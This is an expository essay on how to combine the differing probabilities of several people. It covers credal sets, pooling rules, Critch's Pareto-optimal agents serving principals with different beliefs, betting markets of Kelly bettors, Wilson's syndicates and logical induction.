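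Caution is another argument for keeping the set. Elkin and Pettigrew describe a couple shopping for a used car, which one of them values at $9,999 and the other at $6,000. They compromise on $8,000 and then learn that the car is worth only $6,000. If they had used the whole range, they would have bought only at a price that both accepted. But the lesson depends on which of them is right. If the car had been worth $9,999, refusing to pay $8,000 would have meant missing a bargain. The condition that Elkin and Pettigrew draw from the example considers only regret about bad trades, not missed ones, so it favours sets from the start.

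### The case against

A set doesn't record how many members hold each view. *Reliable Uncertain Evidence Modeling in Bayesian Networks by Credal Networks* (2018) describes the case where two sources are at opposite extremes and all the others agree. Suppose 98 forecasters give an event a probability of 0.6, one gives 0.01 and another gives 0.99. Their convex hull runs from 0.01 to 0.99, which is nearly useless, while the linear pool, the logarithmic pool and the median are all about 0.6.

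An expert who knows that the group keeps a set can exploit this by reporting an extreme opinion. In a linear pool of 100 members with equal weights, one member can move the result by at most one percentage point. The logarithmic pool offers less protection, because if one member gives a state zero probability, the pool does too.

Robert Nau, a decision theorist, objected that consulting more people should at least sometimes make us more certain, but taking the union of their opinions never does. Stewart and Ojea Quintana reply that whether pooling should make us more certain depends on its purpose. They argue that larger groups have less in common, and that a group should reduce its uncertainty by gathering evidence. Someone who consults experts in order to learn from them should instead update on their opinions as evidence, giving more weight to the reliable ones. This reply is fair but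 concedes a lot, since many people who want to combine probabilities are trying to learn from experts, and it implies that they shouldn't use the hull.

Sets can also respond strangely to new information. Seidenfeld describes one such effect, called *dilation*. Suppose Amy and Bob toss a fair coin and are offered a bet that pays £1 if it rains and the coin lands heads, or if it stays dry and the coin lands tails. Before they look at the coin, both give the bet a 1/2 chance of winning and would buy it for 49p. If they see heads, Amy's probability falls to 0.3 and Bob's rises to 0.7, and if they see tails, the reverse happens. Either result turns their agreement into a disagreement, so they might prefer not to look even though looking is free. An average with equal weights would stay at 0.5. But the set describes the pair accurately, since they do disagree about the bet once they have seen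 the coin.

### When each member knows something different

So far the members have had the same evidence. Suppose instead that Nina and Owen both start at 0.5 and run separate tests. Each test favours a crack by 4 to 1, so Nina and Owen both move to 0.8. The linear pool, the logarithmic pool and the hull all give 0.8 too. But the tests are independent once we know whether there is a crack, so together they favour a crack by 16 to 1, and the correct probability is 0.94.

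The philosopher David Christensen makes a similar point about two doctors. One is 97% confident about a dosage and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident. Christensen thinks the first doctor should become more confident. Elkin and Wheeler call this absurd, because the colleague is slightly more worried about a mistake, but they assume that the doctors have the same evidence. There is little reason to go above 97% if both have read the same chart, but Christensen's advice seems right if they examined the patient separately.

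A *multiplicative pool* can produce a probability outside the range of the members' probabilities, because it multiplies them without requiring the weights to add up to 1. Elkin and Pettigrew compare it with the logarithmic pool in a case where one person has seen 20 heads in 100 tosses of a coin and another has seen 80 in 200. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool treats this as 50 heads in 150 tosses, half the evidence. The multiplicative pool can give each person a weight of 1, which produces the correct total of 100 heads in 300 tosses.

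The drawback of multiplying odds is that it double-counts anything the members have in common. If Nina and Owen had both started at 0.2 before their separate tests, both would now be at 0.5. The correct combined probability would be 0.8, but multiplying their odds gives 0.5 because it counts the low prior twice. The group can correct this by dividing out the extra copy of the prior, but only if it knows what the prior was. Elkin and Pettigrew remark that it would often be easier to ask the members for their evidence.

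Forecasters sometimes *extremise* an average, which means pushing it further from 1/2. This can help, but no fixed amount is right in every case. If Nina and Owen start at 0.5 and their tests are independent, doubling the average of their log-odds gives the correct probability, 0.94. If they have both read the same test report, 0.8 is already correct and extremising makes the forecast worse.

Stewart and Ojea Quintana acknowledge that the hull doesn't combine private evidence. They consider this a virtue because they think one member's information shouldn't become part of the consensus until the others accept it. But this can have the odd effect that new evidence widens the set. If Nina puts the probability of a crack at 0.8 and Owen puts it at 0.2, and only Nina sees a result that favours a crack by 4 to 1, the set goes from 0.2–0.8 to 0.2–0.94.

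### What accuracy can settle

Perhaps we could choose a method by checking which forecasts turn out best. For estimates $a_1, \dots, a_n$ of a quantity whose true value is $t$, with average $\bar a$,

$$(\bar a - t)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i - t)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2$$

The squared error of the average is therefore smaller than the average squared error, unless all the estimates are the same. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, three people guess that a marrow weighs 100, 94 and 93 kilograms, and it weighs 91. Their squared errors average 31.3, and the squared error of their average guess is 21.8. Elkin and Pettigrew note that only an equally weighted linear pool guarantees this improvement whatever the truth is.

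The guarantee only compares the average with a member picked at random, so some members can still do better. The best guess at the fair was off by 2 kilograms, while the average was off by 4.7. Measured in kilograms, averaging didn't help, since the three people were also off by 4.7 on average. It helps by that measure only when some guesses are too high and others too low. Elkin and Pettigrew cite Soll and Larrick's finding that people's estimates often fall on both sides of the truth.

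There is also a problem for someone who wants to learn from two experts by averaging. Suppose you would adopt either expert's probability if you heard only that one, and would adopt the average if you heard both. Call their probabilities $X$ and $Y$. On hearing $X$ alone, you must expect the average to equal $X$, so you must expect $Y$ to equal $X$. The same holds the other way round. It follows that

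$$E[XY] = E[X^2] = E[Y^2], \quad \text{so} \quad E[(X-Y)^2] = 0$$

and you must be certain that the experts will agree. If you think they might not, no prior can justify all three responses.

Comparing an average with a set is harder because we first need a way to score the set, and our choice of score would decide the question before we looked at any forecasts. Suppose Nina and Owen keep the range from 0.2 to 0.8 for the probability that a blade is cracked. If we scored a set by its most accurate member, the range from 0 to 1 would always get a perfect score. If we used the least accurate member, Nina and Owen's range would have a squared error of 0.64 whether or not the blade was cracked, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5.

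More sophisticated scores have a related problem. For ordinary probabilities, statisticians use scores under which each forecaster expects their own probability to do better than any other. Elkin and Pettigrew report several proofs that no score for sets can do the same, because under any such score, people who hold certain sets will rate an alternative above their own. They mention a possible solution by Jason Konek, but its details are unfinished.

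Accuracy gives a group reason to keep its distribution inside the convex hull of its members' distributions. Elkin and Pettigrew show that for any distribution outside the hull, there is another that every member expects to be more accurate. For example, Rodrigo and Stefan would both expect an improvement if the group lowered its probability of a dry day from 0.515 to 0.5. This argument assumes that the members have no further evidence to combine, so it doesn't apply to Nina and Owen when they run separate tests. Inside the hull, if one member expects a change to improve the forecast, some other member expects it to make the forecast worse. The members' expectations about accuracy therefore give them no agreed reason to pick one distribution from the hull, and no reason to keep them all.

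## What does an efficient agent for principals with different beliefs do?

Every pooling method produces beliefs for the group as a whole, but an agent that serves several principals may not need group beliefs. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) shows that an agent that only has to be Pareto-optimal should judge each principal's interests by that principal's own beliefs and, over time, favour the principals whose beliefs best predict what it observes. Critch and Russell prove the same result in a slightly different form.

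Critch's examples range from a couple who buy a domestic robot to two nations that could either build a powerful AI system together or race to build separate ones. If a shared system would miss gains that both nations could have had, they have less reason to build one together.

### Two models of the world

Each principal has its own model of the agent's task. The model covers the states the world might be in, how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, how likely the agent is to make each observation in each state, and how much utility the principal assigns to each possible history. The principals only have to agree on which actions the agent can take, what it might observe and how many steps it has, so they can use different lists of states. The agent can choose between policies at random before it starts.

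We can plot each policy as a point, with one principal's expected utility on each axis, calculated from that principal's own beliefs. Because the agent can randomise, the points fill a convex polygon, and the Pareto-optimal policies lie along its upper right edge. Through each of them we can draw a straight line that keeps the whole polygon on one side. The slope of the line gives two non-negative weights, and the policy maximises

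$$w_1\,E_1[U_1] + w_2\,E_2[U_2]$$

where $E_1$ and $E_2$ are expectations under each principal's own beliefs. This is the ex ante utilitarian rule, applied to whole policies. (If one weight is zero, the agent also has to break ties in favour of the principal it ignores.)

Critch then imagines a coin that lands on 1 with probability $w_1$ and on 2 with probability $w_2$. If it lands on 1, the world works as principal 1 believes and outcomes are scored by principal 1's utility function. If it lands on 2, the same holds for principal 2. The agent never sees the coin. Its expected utility in this imaginary problem equals the weighted sum above, so a policy is Pareto-optimal for the two principals when it is the best policy for a single Bayesian facing this problem.

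That Bayesian would learn about the coin from what it observes. Let $h$ be everything the agent has seen and done so far, and let $L_i(h)$ be the probability that principal $i$'s model gave to those observations, given the agent's actions. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin landed on $i$ is now

$$w_i(h) = \frac{w_i\,L_i(h)}{\sum_j w_j\,L_j(h)}$$

and the best next action maximises

$$\sum_i w_i(h)\,E_i[U_i \mid h, a]$$

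over the available actions $a$, assuming that the agent will go on following its policy. So the agent multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal gave to what happened. If the principals have the same beliefs, these probabilities are equal, the weights stay fixed, and Harsanyi's rule returns.

The weights depend only on predictions about the agent's observations. If the principals disagree about something the agent never learns about, their weights don't change, but the agent still uses each principal's beliefs on that principal's behalf. For instance, a robot may have to give two principals one sealed box each, when only one box contains a cake. If each principal is confident the cake is in a different box, the robot should give each of them the box they want. A single Bayesian who cared equally about both principals would be indifferent between this and swapping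 the boxes, because one of them gets the cake either way.

The coin is a fiction, and Critch admits that it combines how the world works with what one ought to value, which philosophers usually keep separate. But he suggests it could describe some people's experience. If someone's mind is roughly an efficient mixture of several outlooks, shifting weight towards one of them might feel like discovering the answer to a moral question.

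### Dividing a cake

Critch and Russell illustrate the result with Alice and another Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

If the robot always shares the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when the cake is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

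Suppose the robot starts with equal weights and sees a red cake. It multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, so the weights become 0.45 and 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling. The table shows how it then scores each action.

| | Red cake | Green cake |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's weight | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Bob's weight | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Score for giving it all to Alice | 27 | 3 |
| Score for sharing | 20 | 20 |
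| Score for giving it all to Bob | 3 | 27 |

A robot that kept its weights at one half would score these actions at 15, 20 and 15, so it would share. Critch and Russell also check every other fixed weight. If Alice's weight is below 1/3, the robot gives everything to Bob whatever the colour. Between 1/3 and 2/3 it shares, and above 2/3 it gives everything to Alice. No fixed weight lets the robot give both principals an expected 27, even if it uses the colour to break ties.

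Before the robot sees the cake, equal weights already favour the bet, which scores 27, over sharing, which scores 20. The robot has to shift its weights later to carry out that plan, but this doesn't mean that it changes its mind about how much each principal matters.

The outcome isn't very sensitive to the starting weights, since the robot makes the bet if Alice's starting weight is between 2/11 and 9/11. The outcome is more sensitive to how much the principals disagree. If each were only 60% sure of their colour, each would expect 18 from the bet, and the robot would share.

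### How far the weights can move

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, Alice expects her weight to average 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 after the robot sees the cake, and Bob expects the same for his. They can't both be right, and over a long series of observations one of them may lose almost all influence.

Say the robot makes 100 observations, each red or green. Both principals treat the observations as independent, but Alice gives red a probability of 60% each time and Bob gives it 40%. If 60 observations are red, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's is multiplied by 1.5 sixty times and divided by 1.5 forty times. She ends up with more than 3,000 times his weight, although their disagreement was mild. (Wealth can move between traders in a market in a similar way.) Bob would lose much less weight if his prior let him learn from the earlier observations, because his later predictions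 would then move closer to hers.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) based an algorithm on the imaginary coin in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. Their agent treats the principals' weights as its belief about the coin. It plans with point-based value iteration, a standard method that works out what to do for a sample of possible beliefs (here, 331) and generalises from them.

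They tested it on a small grid representing a frozen lake. Principal 1 wants the agent to reach one goal and believes that every move succeeds. Principal 2 wants it to reach another goal and believes that each move has a 0.2 chance of sending the agent to the wrong neighbouring square. When every move succeeded, the agent first headed for principal 2's goal, then turned towards principal 1's after eight moves. Principal 1 had given those eight successes a probability of 1 and principal 2 about 0.17 (0.8⁸), so the odds had moved about sixfold in principal 1's favour.

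When the ice really was slippery, the agent slipped on its first move. Principal 1 had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero. Under this rule a weight of zero can never recover, so a principal that is certain of something risks losing all its weight permanently. The experiment confirms that the algorithm settles bets as the theorem requires, but Desai and colleagues wrote both principals' beliefs by hand, so the experiment doesn't show how real principals would react.

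### A complete ranking without one prior

Pareto optimality alone doesn't give the agent complete preferences, because many policies can be Pareto optimal. Once the principals fix the weights, the agent can rank any two acts. Its preferences are transitive, satisfy the independence condition and match every preference the principals share. This is consistent with the impossibility theorems, because the agent's preferences violate the one remaining requirement, that the value of an outcome must not depend on the state.

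To see this, take any probability distribution $q$ that gives every state some probability. The ex ante utilitarian rule's score for an act $f$ is

$$V(f) = \sum_i w_i \sum_s p_i(s)\,u_i(f(s)) = \sum_s q(s)\,v(s, f(s))$$

where

$$v(s,x) = \sum_i \frac{w_i\,p_i(s)}{q(s)}\,u_i(x)$$

So the agent maximises expected utility with the prior $q$ and the state-dependent utility function $v$. But $q$ cancels out, so we could have chosen any other prior and adjusted $v$ to fit. Here are two descriptions of the same cake-dividing robot:

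| | Probability of red 0.5 | Probability of red 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Red cake: all to Alice, shared, all to Bob | 27, 20, 3 | 18, 13.3, 2 |
| Green cake: all to Alice, shared, all to Bob | 3, 20, 27 | 6, 40, 54 |
| Expected utility of the bet | 27 | 27 |
| Expected utility of sharing | 20 | 20 |

If $q$ is the linear pool of the principals' priors, the fractions in $v$ are the updated weights from Critch's recursion. In the Dick and Jane example, where the rule valued the middle prize differently depending on $E$, Jane's weight rises from 1/2 to 3/4 if $E$ happens and falls to 0.44 if it doesn't.

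Ordinary expected utility theory gets a unique probability by assuming that some outcomes have the same value in every state. *State-Dependent Utilities*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, points out that the probability is unique only relative to that assumption. If we assume that sharing the cake is equally good whatever its colour, the robot's probability of red must be 0.5. If we instead assume this about giving it all to Alice, the probability is 0.9, the same as Alice's own, and if we assume it about giving it all to Bob, the probability is 0.1. The robot's choices fit all three descriptions equally well.

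*Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* finds that dropping the requirement of state independence avoids the impossibility result and allows a continuum of compromises between two Bayesians, but that preferences then leave an agent's probabilities and utilities badly underdetermined. Mongin (1998), in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts and State-Dependent Utility-Theory*, proves a related result in which the members' own utilities may also depend on the state.

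In online discussions of how AI agents might cooperate, a version of this relabelling is called "probability as caring". Before a fair coin toss, someone could decide that everything good will be worth nine times as much to her if the coin lands heads. She will then choose exactly like someone who gives heads a probability of 90% and values things equally either way. So we can describe Alice and Bob as both giving red a probability of 50%, with Alice caring nine times as much about what happens if the cake is red and Bob nine times as much about what happens if it is green. They now have a common prior, so Harsanyi's theorem applies, and it leads to the same bet. If one of them considers a colour impossible, that person doesn't care what happens if the cake is that colour, and the other can then have all of it.

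The trick lets the composite make choices, but it doesn't produce a shared forecast. Alice is still 90% sure the cake will be red. So the composite has complete preferences even though its members still disagree, and an observer couldn't infer an opinion about the colour from its choices.

### Less cake whatever the colour

The bet looks worse if we add up what Alice and Bob actually receive. Sharing gives them a total utility of 40. Under the bet, one of them gets 30 and the other gets nothing, whatever colour the cake is. The robot therefore prefers a policy whose total utility is lower in every state.

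Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, describe this as a conflict between respecting unanimity and *statewise dominance*, or monotonicity, which favours an act if its outcome is better in every state. In the duel, one of their examples, unanimity seems the worse guide because the agreement is spurious. In another, statewise dominance seems the worse guide. A father can pay for a three-year degree for each of his two children, or for eight years of study for whichever child does better in the next school test. Each child thinks they have only a 1/3 chance of doing better and cares only about their own years at university, so both prefer the certain three years to an expected 2.67. But a group that adds up the children's years must prefer the competition, because it always produces eight years in total and the two degrees produce six.

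Someone who thinks it's reasonable to pay for two degrees can't reject the robot's bet just because it violates statewise dominance. They can still object that Alice and Bob's agreement is spurious, like the duellists'.

Ceron and Vergopoulos propose a compromise in which the group values an act at

$$\gamma \sum_i a_i\,EU_i(f) + (1-\gamma)\,EU_0(f)$$

Here the weights $a_i$ add up to 1, $EU_i$ is the expected utility of $f$ for member $i$, and $EU_0$ is the expected value of the weighted sum of the members' utilities under the group's own prior. With equal weights, the cake bet is worth $27\gamma + 15(1-\gamma)$, so the group prefers it to sharing if $\gamma$ is above 5/12. The group refuses the duel if $\gamma$ is below 20/21 and pays for two degrees if $\gamma$ is above 3/4. A group with $\gamma$ between 3/4 and 20/21 would therefore forbid the duel, educate both children and let Alice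 and Bob bet.

If the members have diverse tastes and those with any influence don't share a prior, the group respects all unanimous preferences only when $\gamma = 1$ and satisfies statewise dominance only when $\gamma = 0$, so intermediate values satisfy neither condition. Ceron and Vergopoulos also show that, for preferences of this kind, statewise dominance holds exactly when state independence does. We therefore can't remove the robot's willingness to give up total utility while keeping its lack of a definite prior, or the reverse.

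### When the loser wants out

If the cake is red, Bob would like to go back to sharing, but Alice wouldn't. If both update on what the robot has seen, its policy remains Pareto-optimal from that point on, so they never both want to change it. The danger is that the loser could force a change.

Critch and Russell say that efficient contracts could make negotiations more successful if the principals stay willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. They also note that principals usually keep some control over their agents, which their model leaves out. If the loser could disable the robot unless it shared the cake, neither principal could count on collecting a win, and both would be back at 20, which is 7 less than each expects from a binding commitment.

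Desai and colleagues looked at when a losing principal might be tempted to quit. At each step of the frozen lake runs, they simulated the rest of the task 100 times under the losing principal's beliefs and averaged the rewards. While the agent was heading for principal 2's goal, principal 2 expected to do well, and its estimate fell sharply only when the agent turned away. Principal 1's estimate plummeted at the first slip. So a principal can suddenly be tempted to quit, possibly when much of the work is already done.

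### Bargaining over the weights

The theorem also doesn't determine which weights the principals should choose. A policy that serves Alice and ignores Bob is Pareto-optimal, but Bob wouldn't agree to it. Each principal will compare the deal with what they could get without one, which negotiators call the best alternative to a negotiated agreement.

Even if the principals agree on weights, this may not determine which policy the robot follows. With a weight of 9/11 for Alice, the robot is indifferent between the bet and a policy of giving her a red cake and sharing a green one. Bob values the bet at 27 and the other policy at only 18. If he could get 20 on his own, he would need an assurance that the robot would choose the bet. Critch suggests adjusting the principals' utility functions very slightly to remove such ties.

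Critch expects the principals to exaggerate how well they could do alone, in order to get a larger weight. They might also misreport their beliefs, and the cake example shows how this could benefit them. Suppose the robot uses equal starting weights and whatever probabilities the principals report. Each principal can report their real 90% or pretend to be undecided. The table gives Alice's expected utility and then Bob's, each calculated from that person's real beliefs.

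| | Bob reports 90% green | Bob reports 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Alice reports 90% red | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| Alice reports 50% | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

Suppose Bob is honest and Alice claims to be undecided. If the cake is red, she still has five times Bob's weight and gets all of it. If it is green, she has 36% of the weight instead of the 10% she would have had by being honest, which is enough for the robot to share the cake. She gains 2 and Bob loses 9 in expectation. Alice and Bob face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by claiming to be undecided, whatever the other reports, but if both do it, they end up worse off than if both were honest. Their reports no longer differ, so the robot shares the cake and each expects 20 instead of 27.

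The assumption of common knowledge of priors rules this out, along with the more ordinary case in which one principal has seen something the other hasn't. If Bob has talked to the baker, his confidence in green is evidence for Alice, and she may want to learn what he knows before they instruct the robot. Critch suggests that she might give up some of her weight in exchange for the information. After the trade, they might no longer disagree enough to bet.

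## Do bets among the members produce one shared probability?

The cake-dividing robot settles a bet on behalf of its principals, but members with their own money can also bet directly with each other. Suppose Ravi and Greta watch someone draw balls, each red or green, from an urn, replacing each ball before the next draw. Ravi gives every draw a 0.9 chance of being red, and Greta gives it 0.1. An outsider could pay Greta 20p for a ticket that pays £1 if the next ball is red, then sell it to Ravi for 80p. Both would be pleased with the deal, and the outsider would make 60p whatever the colour.

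If Ravi and Greta first trade with each other until neither wants another ticket, the outsider can no longer do this, because both will quote the same price. That price looks like the pair's probability for red, although it differs from both Ravi's probability and Greta's.

### Kelly bettors

How many tickets they trade depends on their attitudes to risk. Someone who cared only about expected money would stake everything on any favourable bet, and would almost certainly go bankrupt eventually. A *Kelly bettor* instead maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which makes wealth grow fastest over a long series of bets. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) analyses a market in which everyone bets this way.

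Let a member have wealth $w$ and give red a probability of $p$, and let a ticket cost $m$. If the member buys $q$ tickets (or sells them, if $q$ is negative), the expected logarithm of their wealth is

$$p\,\ln\big(w + (1-m)q\big) + (1-p)\,\ln\big(w - mq\big)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives the best number of tickets:

$$q = \frac{w\,(p-m)}{m(1-m)}$$

Every buyer needs a seller, so these quantities must add up to zero across the members. If $w_i$ is member $i$'s share of the total wealth, this happens at exactly one price:

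$$m = \sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

So the price is a linear pool of the members' probabilities, weighted by wealth. Substituting $q$ into the member's wealth gives $w\,p/m$ if the ball is red and $w\,(1-p)/(1-m)$ if it is green. Wealth therefore updates by Bayes' rule, as the principals' weights did in the cake-dividing robot.

Say Ravi and Greta start with £50 each, and Ravi buys 80 tickets from Greta at 50p each, for £40. If the ball is red, she pays him £80, which leaves him with £90 and her with £10.

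| Draws so far | Ravi's wealth | Greta's wealth | Price of a ticket on red |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | £50 | £50 | 0.50 |
| red | £90 | £10 | 0.82 |
| red, red | £98.78 | £1.22 | 0.89 |
| red, green | £50 | £50 | 0.50 |

A Bayesian who began by thinking Ravi's and Greta's descriptions of the urn were equally likely to be true would quote the same prices. But nobody in this market has learned anything. Although Greta has less money to bet after two red balls, she still gives the next one a 0.1 chance of being red.

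The starting wealth serves as the imaginary Bayesian's prior. If Ravi had begun with £75 and Greta with £25, the first price would have been 70p, even if he was richer only because he had inherited money.

### One price, two beliefs

Betting makes Ravi and Greta agree about further small bets without changing their beliefs. Once Ravi has bought his 80 tickets, he will have £90 if the ball is red and £10 if it is green. With logarithmic utility, an extra pound is worth about 1/90 to him if the ball is red and 1/10 if it is green. Multiplying by his probabilities gives 0.9 × 1/90 = 0.01 for red and 0.1 × 1/10 = 0.01 for green. He therefore values a pound paid on red the same as a pound paid on green, and won't buy or sell another ticket at 50p, although he is still 90% sure of red. The same applies to Greta with the colours swapped.

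Before they traded, the pair had no shared preference about buying a ticket at any price between 10p and 90p. Now they agree about every small bet on the next draw, provided that whoever takes the bet keeps the proceeds. Their priors still differ, although anyone who saw only the shared price for these bets might think that both had a probability of 0.5. If they enjoyed holidays equally whether rich or poor, and someone offered them a choice between a holiday if the ball is red and the same holiday if it is green, Ravi would choose red and Greta would choose green.

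### How well the price learns

The price can also be a good forecast. Suppose that member $i$ gave the whole sequence of draws so far a probability of $P_i$, and that the market gave it $P_m$ (the product of its prices for what happened). Member $i$'s share of the wealth is now $w_iP_i/P_m$. No share can exceed 1, so

$$P_m \ge w_i\,P_i$$

For Ravi and Greta, this means the market always gives the sequence at least half the probability that the better forecaster gave it, even if an adversary chooses the balls.

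Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors who started with equal wealth and held fixed beliefs spread at random between 0 and 1. The event they bet on had a true probability of 0.5, and the price closely followed the event's observed frequency. After 15 rounds of one run, the event had happened 10 times, and bettors whose probability was near 2/3 held the most wealth. The distribution of wealth closely matched the posterior of a Bayesian who started with a uniform prior and saw the same results.

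Many gamblers find Kelly's rule too risky and stake only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to following the full rule with a belief partway between one's own and the market price, so staking less can also express doubt about one's own opinion. However, the market price then no longer matches the belief of a Bayesian who thinks the draws are independent, the urn stays the same, and only its contents are uncertain. The order of the draws shouldn't matter to that Bayesian, but if Ravi and Greta both halve their stakes, red followed by green leaves the price at about 46p, while green followed by red leaves it at 54p. In a simulation in which every bettor staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price kept fluctuating and depended too heavily on recent results.

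### When a group acts like one investor

Logarithmic utility is a special case. The economist Robert Wilson used the term *syndicate* for a group that must make a joint decision under uncertainty and then share the payoff. In 1968 he asked when a syndicate acts like a single Bayesian.

Suppose that the group receives a total of $x$ in state $s$ and divides it to maximise the weighted sum of the members' utilities, with each weight $a_i$ multiplied by that member's own probability of the state. If every member has logarithmic utility, the best division gives each a share proportional to $a_i\,p_i(s)$. An extra pound for the group is then worth

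$$\Big(\sum_i a_i\,p_i(s)\Big) \times \frac{1}{x}$$

The first factor depends only on the state and the second only on the money, so the group ranks joint projects like a Bayesian with logarithmic utility whose prior is a linear pool.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, because the syndicate's ranking covers only the group's total payoff, whereas the theorems also apply to acts that specify who gets what. Ravi and Greta both prefer their bet to keeping £50 each, but a Bayesian who gave red a probability of 0.5 and added up their utilities would prefer that they each keep £50.

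The two factors can't always be separated. *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1981) gives an example in which one member has logarithmic utility and the other values money by its square root. We can see the effect by giving Greta square-root utility and having the pair maximise the unweighted sum of their expected utilities. If they have £1 to divide whatever the colour of the ball, they act on small outside bets as if red had a probability of 0.64. If they have £100 to divide, the figure falls to 0.20, although neither has changed their mind about the urn. Greta is less averse to risk than Ravi, so as the pair get richer, she takes on more of the risk and her opinion counts for more.

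In general, when members share risks efficiently, each one's influence on the group's probabilities is proportional to their *risk tolerance* (Gollier 2003, *Who should we believe?*). Risk tolerance, $-u'(c)/u''(c)$, measures how much risk a person is willing to take when they have an amount $c$. If Greta refused to take any risk, the price would be Ravi's 0.9. Each member's influence stays the same as the group gets richer only if everyone's risk tolerance rises linearly with wealth, at the same slope, a condition Wilson had found earlier.

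Logarithmic utility meets this condition, because risk tolerance then equals wealth. The condition also holds if the members' risk tolerances don't depend on wealth, and the price is then a logarithmic pool. Rodrigo and Stefan both gave a dry day a probability of 1/2 but disagreed about how hard it would rain otherwise. If they were equally tolerant of risk and their combined wealth didn't depend on the weather, they would trade tickets on a dry day at about 51.5p. The price is above 50p because each has bet on his own forecast of the rain and expects to win if it rains, which makes an extra pound more useful to him on a dry day.

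Wilson also claimed that a group whose members disagree acts like one Bayesian only if, in each state, every member's payment is a linear function of the group's total. Amershi and Stoeckenius showed that linear sharing is sufficient but not necessary. In an adapted version of their counterexample, Ravi and Greta again have logarithmic utility and equal weights, and they are joined by Ines, who has square-root utility and a probability of 0.5 for red. Ravi and Greta together act like a Bayesian with a probability of 0.5. Ines shares that probability, so all three can act like one Bayesian, but Greta and Ines couldn't do so without Ravi. In the published version, *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (1983), Amershi and Stoeckenius prove that sharing must be linear for a group to act like one Bayesian whatever its members believe.

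Economists who want a single investor to stand in for a whole market have worked around these limits. In *Consensus Consumer and Intertemporal Asset Pricing with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, Jouini and Napp (2007) keep a single prior but have to add a correction, which in standard cases is larger when beliefs are more dispersed. Norman (2025), in *Ambiguity-Averse Aggregation under Heterogeneous Beliefs*, avoids the correction by giving the investor a set of priors (a credal set) and having it judge each option by its lowest expected utility. So even when every member is a Bayesian and the market has one set of prices, a credal set can describe the whole more naturally than a single prior, although the investor's preferences are still complete.

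### Who ends up with the money

Over time, bets might end the disagreement by driving out the members who are wrong. Economists call this the *market selection hypothesis*. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, showed that among traders who discount the future equally and choose how much to save, those who predict accurately prosper and the others are driven out of the market. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to every Pareto-optimal way of dividing consumption over time, and therefore to *complete markets*, in which people can bet on every event that matters to them.

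Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, explain why. Ravi is certain that about 90% of the balls will be red in the long run, so he is willing to promise Greta everything he owns if the share turns out to be 10%. She promises him everything she owns if it turns out to be 90%. If the urn is 90% red, he ends up with everything. Their attitudes to risk don't affect this result, as long as the economy's total resources stay within fixed bounds.

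The market then has one prior, but only because one member is left and its prior is that member's. A group that bets doesn't choose this member in advance, and every member expects to win.

The member who wins the bets may still be wrong. If 60% of the balls are red, Ravi's description is closer to the truth than Greta's, so he gradually takes her money and the price moves from 0.5 towards 0.9, which is a much worse forecast. As *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* points out, a market that selects the most accurate member loses any accuracy that came from opposite errors balancing out.

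In a complete market, how much a member owns in the long run depends on patience as well as accuracy, through the probability they gave to the events that happened multiplied by their discount factor for every period that has passed. For example, one member might correctly give red a probability of 0.6 and discount each period by a factor of 0.95, while another wrongly gives it 0.5 and discounts by 0.98. After 100 draws with 60 red balls, accuracy has improved the first member's relative position by a factor of about 7.5, but patience has improved the second's by about 22, so the second will eventually own almost everything despite having the wrong belief.

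Incomplete markets can favour inaccurate members even if everyone is equally patient. Blume and Easley describe optimists who push an asset's price so high that accurate traders sensibly prefer to spend their money now. The accurate traders then save so little that they eventually disappear from the market. If a complete set of bets were available, they could bet directly against the optimists' mistake.

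### A reasoner whose probabilities are prices

Computer scientists have used a market to build the beliefs of a single reasoner. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and co-authors, describes a reasoner that is uncertain about mathematics because it may know all the axioms needed to settle a statement but not have had time to find the proof. Each day it publishes a price between 0 and 1 for a share in every mathematical sentence, and the price serves as its probability that the sentence is true. A theorem prover gradually settles more sentences as the days pass.

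The reasoner's imagined opponents are traders, computer programs that respond to each day's prices with orders to buy and sell. A trader exploits the reasoner if, roughly, it makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trader can exploit it. If a fast program could detect a pattern of low prices for some kind of sentence, a trader could keep buying those shares at a profit, so a logical inductor has to correct the pattern. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives the main theorem, that a computable logical inductor exists for any such theorem prover.

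Some sentences can be neither proved nor disproved. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) notes that if shares paid out only when someone proved the sentence, their price would be the probability that the sentence gets proved, not that it is true. A share in such a sentence and a share in its negation would then both be worthless. Logical induction instead checks whether traders can afford their bets in every world that is still consistent with what the theorem prover has found. In each of these worlds, one of the two shares is worth £1, so their prices should add up to £1 in the long run even if neither ever pays.

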